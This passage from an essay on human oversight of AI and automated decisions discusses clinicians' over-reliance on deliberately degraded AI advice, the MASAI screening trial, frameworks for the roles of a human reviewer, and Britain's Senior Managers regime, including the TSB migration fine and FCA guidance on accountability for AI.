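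The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but they had edited its advice so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the advice before they answered. The other half answered first and could change their answers after seeing it, a technique meant to keep people thinking for themselves.

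The participants became less accurate as the AI got worse. They were right about 81% of the first ten recordings and 58% of the last ten. The AI was wrong about all of the last ten, and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right only when they disagreed with it. They therefore accepted its wrong advice 42% of the time.

That is much better than blind obedience, but still worse than working without the AI. Participants who had to answer before seeing the advice were about as accurate on their own at the end as at the beginning. But some of them gave up correct answers after seeing the advice, and the group's final answers in the last block were right only 52% of the time, about chance. Participants who saw the advice first scored 65%.

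Only six of them said afterwards, without being asked, that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly. The participants who answered first also lost confidence in their own initial judgements, even though these had not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest tentatively that the claim of 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves before doubting the system.

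The participants had no patient to examine or medical history to consult, and hospital systems rarely deteriorate from excellent to useless within 40 recordings. In the last block, the sound and the on-screen picture also came from different recordings. The researchers intended this mismatch as an extra warning, but it obscures how much of the final drop the bad advice caused. More experience doesn't seem to have protected participants, although the trial included only 11 senior physicians and could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

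The first block shows a different problem. The AI alone would have been right 90% of the time, but participants using it were right only 81% of the time. A reviewer therefore costs about 9 correct answers in every 100 while the system works and saves about 58 when it fails completely. If p is the share of the time that the system is in complete failure, and it otherwise works normally, adding the reviewer pays off when

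58p > 9(1 − p)

which means that p must be above about 13%. A hospital whose system failed on one day in eight would surely stop using it. The calculation treats every mistake as equally serious and ignores the partial failures in between, but it shows why checking each output isn't always the best way to guard against a breakdown.

The failure would have been easier to notice if the results had been looked at together. If the system were right 90% of the time, its chance of getting five or more of ten recordings wrong would be about 1 in 600. A hospital that confirmed ten diagnoses a week with an ultrasound scan would probably have noticed the fall to 50% almost immediately. Schlicker and colleagues also think hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to spot a malfunction, because they can track the system's performance across many patients.

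### When people do improve on the machine

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but when people were better than the AI at the task, the combination tended to do better than either. This suggests that a human check is most useful when the reviewer has information the system lacks. The caseworker could have such information about a misread payslip, but only if he opens the file.

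Breast cancer screening in Sweden is a more practical example. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system gave each scan a risk score, and two radiologists read only the riskiest scans while one read the rest. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that this method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under normal screening, with 44% less reading work. The rate of false alarms was similar.

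The radiologists in MASAI made the final decisions, as Article 14 would require, and the results were good. The trial doesn't show how much they contributed, because no group relied on the AI alone. It does show that an arrangement of people and software, carefully designed and tested as a whole, can work better than the one it replaces. The AI helped decide which scans most needed the radiologists' attention, rather than only adding a recommendation for tired readers to accept.

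People can also distrust a system too much. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that ten described over-reliance on AI or similar biases among clinicians. Others described clinicians dismissing alerts, or losing trust after seeing a few errors even when the system was performing within its expected limits. Training reviewers only to be suspicious could therefore replace over-reliance with excessive distrust.

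### Deciding what the human is for

Crootof and colleagues argue that legislators often add a human reviewer without deciding what the reviewer is supposed to achieve. Humans and machines are good at different things, so legislators expect the combination to have the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The approach fails because combining humans and machines creates new problems, such as a physician abandoning a correct diagnosis.

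"Humans in the Loop" lists nine roles a human might have in an AI system. The obvious one is correcting errors, but a human may also take over in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, or treat the person affected with dignity. Others slow the process down, help people use the system, or bear liability. A human may even be there only to preserve a job, or to show that somebody has done something about the risk.

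These roles need different people and working conditions. If the city wants someone to treat the cleaner with respect, the caseworker should meet her, and his skill at spotting errors may not matter much. If it wants him to catch errors, he needs her documents and twenty minutes. If it only wants someone to hold liable, his signature is enough, and he could easily become a moral crumple zone. A law that requires "human oversight" without specifying the role lets an organisation choose the cheapest one.

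Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to regulate. The final Act is better, since it lists what overseers must be able to do and requires deployers to train and support them. Its stated aim of reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights also rules out a human who is there only for show. But that aim covers several roles, and stopping a runaway machine takes different skills from noticing that a benefit refusal is unjust.

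Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight fails easily, but think organisations can design it to work. They propose judging it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which a signature alone can't show. At the least demanding level, a human takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the next level, the human must also detect the system's errors. The most demanding level requires the human and the system together to do better than either would alone. The participants in the heart-sound trial detected some errors but never reached the third level.

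Under their framework, organisations would also name the people responsible for each task. The framework adds a third layer to real-time and systemic oversight, in which compliance officers enforce laws and contracts. More layers could diffuse responsibility, so the assignments have to be specific. The framework is still a proposal, and Gaube and colleagues list what to do when effective oversight is impossible as an open question.

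The benefit office could test its oversight well before the AI Act's deadline. It could take 500 closed claims, plant 50 refusals based on misread documents among them, and have some caseworkers review the claims at 90 a day and others at 22 a day. If they caught 5 of the errors at the faster pace and 35 at the slower one, the quota would be the problem, and the city could no longer plausibly claim that its reviewers had the support they needed. If they caught only 5 at both paces, the city should spend its money on fixing the model instead.

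## Britain's rule that a named manager must answer

The EU's AI Act fines a company when human oversight fails, but leaves the company to decide who inside it has to explain the failure. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes banks decide this in advance, by requiring them to record which executive answers for each important part of the business. This requirement is close to Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands. The regime has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most of the financial industry. Regulators have chosen to rely on it for AI too, although it wasn't written for AI.

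### Executives who said everyone had decided

In 2012 Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, after traders had helped rig LIBOR, an interest rate that contracts around the world relied on. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the commission concluded that top bankers had avoided blame in two ways. Mostly they claimed ignorance, which the commission thought was sometimes deliberate, because executives knew regulators wouldn't punish them for what they couldn't see. Otherwise they said everyone had taken part in the decision. The commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects commit the murder together.

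Regulators already vetted people for senior jobs, but nobody had clearly set out what each person was responsible for. When a bank failed, an "accountability firewall" of collective responsibility protected its executives from penalties. The commission also criticised the "three lines of defence", a system in which business units manage their own risks, a risk department challenges them and internal auditors check both. It thought this system had blurred responsibility and given banks a misplaced sense of security.

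The commission proposed assigning every key responsibility to one senior person, who would remain responsible even after delegating the work or putting the decision to a committee. CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013) objected that singling out individuals was unfair because boards usually take key decisions collectively.

### What the manager takes on

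Two regulators oversee the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets. They publish a list of "prescribed responsibilities", such as preventing financial crime, that a bank must assign to its senior managers. Each manager has a statement of responsibilities setting out what they answer for. The bank keeps a responsibilities map that shows how these statements fit together, which makes it easier to spot a task that nobody owns.

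Under the duty of responsibility, if the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager in charge of that area, but only if he failed to take the steps someone in his position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. A separate conduct rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business within the rules. According to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026), firms must also certify every year that less senior staff who could cause significant harm are fit for their jobs, and basic conduct rules apply to almost everyone.

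The regime doesn't cover welfare offices, but under a similar rule, one member of the benefit office's committee would have a statement making her responsible for the accuracy of the model's refusals. After the cleaner lost her flat, that member would have to explain why caseworkers had five minutes for each file, and she couldn't answer that the whole committee had decided it.

### Who has to prove it

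The commission wanted a stricter rule, under which the senior managers concerned would have to prove that they had taken all reasonable steps once a regulator had successfully acted against their bank. Parliament enacted a version of this reversed burden of proof in 2013, but replaced it with the present duty in 2016, before it had applied to anyone. The government was preparing to extend the regime to many smaller firms and considered the reversal disproportionate for them.

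Suppose regulators investigate 100 managers after breaches at their banks. The evidence shows that 30 took reasonable steps and 20 didn't, but is unclear about the other 50. Under the present rule, the regulator has to prove its case, so it can penalise only 20 managers. It could penalise 70 if managers had to prove that they took reasonable steps. If half of the unclear 50 were in fact careful, the present rule lets 25 careless managers go unpunished, while the reversed rule would punish 25 careful ones.

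A reversed burden of proof would give managers a reason to ask questions and keep the answers, because a manager with no record of them would lose. But it could also reward a careless manager who keeps excellent records. Under the present duty, a thin record can protect a manager, which brings back some of the advantage of ignorance that the commission wanted to remove. Ignorance still isn't entirely safe, because failing to ask an obvious question can itself be unreasonable. The PRA penalised a senior manager for roughly that after a bank's computers failed.

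### TSB changes its computers

TSB is a British bank that split from Lloyds in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid for TSB in 2015, expecting to save money by moving TSB to a version of Sabadell's own system. Sabadell's technology companies, known together as SABIS, would build and run the new system. Carlos Abarca, who had been chief executive of the Spanish part of SABIS, became TSB's chief information officer and took charge of the move.

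The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) reports that his statement of responsibilities included designing and managing the migration. It adds that he was responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS, and that TSB's risk register named him as owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services.

SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, and TSB had no direct contracts with them. By October 2017 the board had been warned that TSB still didn't understand the risks this created. In the same month, a report by Abarca and other executives described problems with the few services that had already moved, such as mobile banking and cash machines. Some of these problems came from configuration errors that testing had missed. TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the remaining services.

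The main move was planned for a weekend in April 2018. In the two weeks before, assurances that the system was ready passed from the suppliers to the board.

| Date in April 2018 | Document | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 10 | Confirmations to SABIS from its four critical suppliers | Expectations that they would be ready, all but one with unfinished tests or tasks |
| 5 | SABIS's letter to Abarca | News that three of the four had confirmed, and that SABIS felt "comfortable" about the remaining tests |
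| 17 | Abarca's attestation | One paragraph stating that SABIS would be ready and that its confirmation "can be relied upon" |
| 18 | Memo presented to the board | 972 pages recommending the move, without SABIS's letter |

The assurance reached the board without the warnings about unfinished work. Abarca didn't check whether SABIS had critically examined what its suppliers told it. He also didn't ask for an updated letter, although the remaining tests finished on April 17, the date of his attestation. The letter was in an online data room with the rest of the evidence, but not in the board's papers.

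The memo was dated only four days before the meeting, and a director reading at two minutes a page would have needed 32 hours to finish it. The directors relied on Abarca's word that SABIS was ready. The bank went ahead, and once the data had moved, returning to the Lloyds system was practically impossible.

The data arrived safely, but online, telephone and branch banking failed. The PRA counted 1.9 million affected customers, and TSB needed about eight months to resolve the disruption. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* reports that the bank paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

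The PRA found that Abarca had failed to take reasonable steps to supervise SABIS. It based his fine on his pay in the last tax year before the failure, and reduced it by 30% because he settled early:

£777,357 × 15% × 70% ≈ £81,620

The two regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million (£29.75 million from the FCA and £18.9 million from the PRA), according to Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023). That is about 600 times Abarca's own fine, which was worth less than six weeks of his pay. A published finding may, however, cost an executive more in lost future earnings than the fine itself.

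Abarca doesn't fit the description of a moral crumple zone, because he had the standing to demand better evidence. He had already been instrumental in postponing the move in 2017. The PRA didn't find that he had been dishonest or reckless, but it did find that TSB as a whole had relied too much on SABIS because both belonged to the same group. Abarca's years at SABIS equipped him to question the company, but may also have made it easier for him to trust it.

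It's less certain that better checking would have prevented the failure, which came mostly from problems with configuration, capacity and coding. A second letter stating good intentions would have achieved nothing, but seriously examining why testing had missed configuration errors in 2017 would have had a better chance of preventing it.

### What the regime has changed

In the PRA's 2020 evaluation of the regime, about 95% of surveyed firms said it was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and knew which answer it hoped for.

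Enforcement has been rare. The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. The firm expected more fines within two years. But Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, written after the government introduced a reform bill in May 2026, reports that regulators had still brought no case under the duty of responsibility. The PRA had used the separate conduct rule against Abarca. In 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but that fine was for his own actions rather than a failure of oversight.

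The small number of cases could mean that managers have become more careful, or that regulators find it hard to prove that a manager's oversight was unreasonable. Abarca was fined five years after the failure, which suggests that proving a case at least takes a long time.

Firms complain most about paperwork. A manager who might have to defend his decisions years later has good reason to collect minutes and signed assurances, whether or not they help him manage. TSB's board received a 972-page memo and still didn't learn that a supplier's tests were unfinished. The PRA addressed this in its notice on Abarca, saying that a bank must actually carry out the oversight its contracts provide for, and that well-drafted agreements aren't enough.

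Some critics also fear scapegoating. Regulators reply that a manager answers only for unreasonable conduct, not for every failure in his area, and the PRA judged Abarca against the range of reasonable responses open to someone in his job. But naming a manager can also give everyone else a reason to stop checking, as seems to have happened when TSB's directors relied on one paragraph from him. The fines on TSB and Abarca didn't require any director to explain why the board had not asked for the letter.

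Personal liability and slow approvals might also deter good candidates. The Financial Conduct Authority's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to streamline senior manager accountability* (2026) reports that the FCA decided 99.7% of applications within the three-month legal limit, and the PRA decided all of its own within that limit. The fear of liability seems exaggerated because so few managers have paid fines, although an investigation lasting several years could harm a career even if it ended without a penalty.

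### Less paperwork, the same duty

In 2025 the government set out to halve the regime's burden on firms. The first changes took effect in April 2026. Firms now have six months to tell regulators about changes to managers' statements and the responsibilities map. They have twelve weeks to apply for approval of a temporary replacement, who can stay in the job until the regulator decides.

The regulators proposed larger changes on October 22, 2026. They would abolish annual certification, which covers around 139,000 people, and remove nine prescribed responsibilities. For some senior posts, a bank would only have to notify the regulator of an appointment, though appointees would still be under the duty of responsibility. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports the FCA's estimate that the yearly cost of compliance would fall by about 53%, or roughly £230 million,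 from £434.5 million. Ending certification would save £133 million, the largest measured part of that reduction.

Most of this leaves the link between senior managers and consequences intact. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that unsuitable people could get through if regulators stop approving some appointments. Another proposal could weaken the evidence in later cases. Firms would keep their statements and maps up to date internally but no longer send in revised versions. After a failure, the regulator would depend on the firm's own files to establish who had been responsible, even though the firm might have an interest in who was blamed.

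The FCA would also abolish "other overall responsibility", the category of senior manager to which Abarca belonged. National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026) says the change would apply to firms that only the FCA regulates, and that the regulators proposed it because firms have overused the category as a catch-all. Responsibilities would move to other senior managers. Someone higher up may have more power to stop a project but will usually know less about the software.

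The consultation closes in January 2027, and the regulators hope to publish final rules by the end of June. Some of the changes depend on Parliament passing the bill.

### No separate manager for AI

Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* notes that the FCA had consulted on whether to create a prescribed responsibility for AI. The regulators have not created one, so responsibility for an AI system falls to managers who already answer for the business that uses it, or for technology and risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) warns that the head of a business area can't simply blame the head of IT when a model causes harm.

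That seems sensible for a bank that uses AI in lending, fraud detection and customer service, because no single AI manager could understand all three well enough to question them. But it also means the lending manager and the technology manager might each think the other checked the model, as Centcom's staff apparently thought Maven had checked its data. The responsibilities map should prevent this, but only if it divides the work on each system between the two managers. Labels like "technology" and "lending" are too broad to show who has to test a new version of a credit model.

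FCA officials told MPs in October 2025, in evidence for the Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2025), that individuals in firms were "on the hook" for harm from AI. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published in January 2026, the committee criticised the regulators for waiting to see what happened. It asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance senior managers needed about AI systems, and urged the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties", which regulators can supervise directly. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Bank of England rejected the criticism that it was waiting, and the Treasury expected to make its first designation decisions during 2026.

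The FCA published its examples of good and poor practice on October 19. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the FCA asks senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, and to seek expert help where they need it. Human oversight has to be meaningful rather than a box-ticking exercise. The FCA had found that some firms deployed AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them, so staff had no clear way to report risks that emerged or to challenge a decision.

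This advice is useful but general, and the FCA says it creates no new expectations. It doesn't specify how many errors a reasonable test should catch or how long a reviewer needs for each case. Mondaq's *FCA's Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) describes a scale on which humans first direct AI, later approve only its key steps, and finally watch it carry out approved actions. The FCA-commissioned review that produced the scale left the senior managers' rules unchanged. As firms move along the scale, managers will have fewer individual decisions to defend and will answer more for the limits they set in advance.

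### A model from outside the bank

Many banks buy AI systems instead of building them. The FCA's examples also cover bought systems, including AI built into another product, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). A supplier may refuse to reveal its training data, and it can replace the model without asking the bank. Foot Anstey warns that such systems may be too opaque for a firm to show that it is following the rules. The FCA has called it a "challenge" for firms to assess whether a supplier's AI fits their own risk standards, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance*.

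The PRA said in the TSB case that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities". Abarca was better placed than many buyers of AI because his supplier belonged to the same group, he had helped run it, and its contract with TSB covered its subcontractors' work. A manager who subscribes to a large technology company's model probably can't demand the same access. He also can't change the model himself, unlike the safety lead in the teams of AI agents.

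But the manager may not need to know how a model works to judge when to suspend it. Suppose a bank buys a model that reads customers' messages and flags people who are struggling with debt. Before using it, staff test it on 500 messages from customers they know to be in difficulty, and it misses 20. The supplier then updates the model, and it misses 40 of another 500 such messages. If the model were still as good as before, a result that bad would almost never occur by chance, so the manager has grounds to suspend it. To do this, he needs notice of each update, staff to label the messages, and the right to stop using the model.

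A named executive can therefore have effective authority over whether and how the bank uses a bought model, even though he has very little over the model itself. It seems fair to judge him on those decisions about its use. If the supplier won't give notice of updates and the bank can't detect them any other way, refusing the contract might be reasonable.

His authority also depends on whether the bank can manage without the model. *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the FCA expects firms to maintain fallback options and to understand how far they rely on a single model. It also reports that 86% of firms now use AI. If a bank has dismissed the staff who used to read the messages, switching the model off would leave nobody to notice customers in trouble. The manager would still have the formal right to stop it but no fallback, much like TSB's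 executives after the weekend when the Lloyds system was no longer available.

In that case, the person who let the bank become dependent on the model may have the most to explain, but could have left by then. Leaving doesn't necessarily end a manager's liability, since the PRA fined Abarca more than three years after he gave up his senior post at TSB. A large supplier may also give little weight to any single bank's complaints, which is the best argument for letting regulators supervise it directly.
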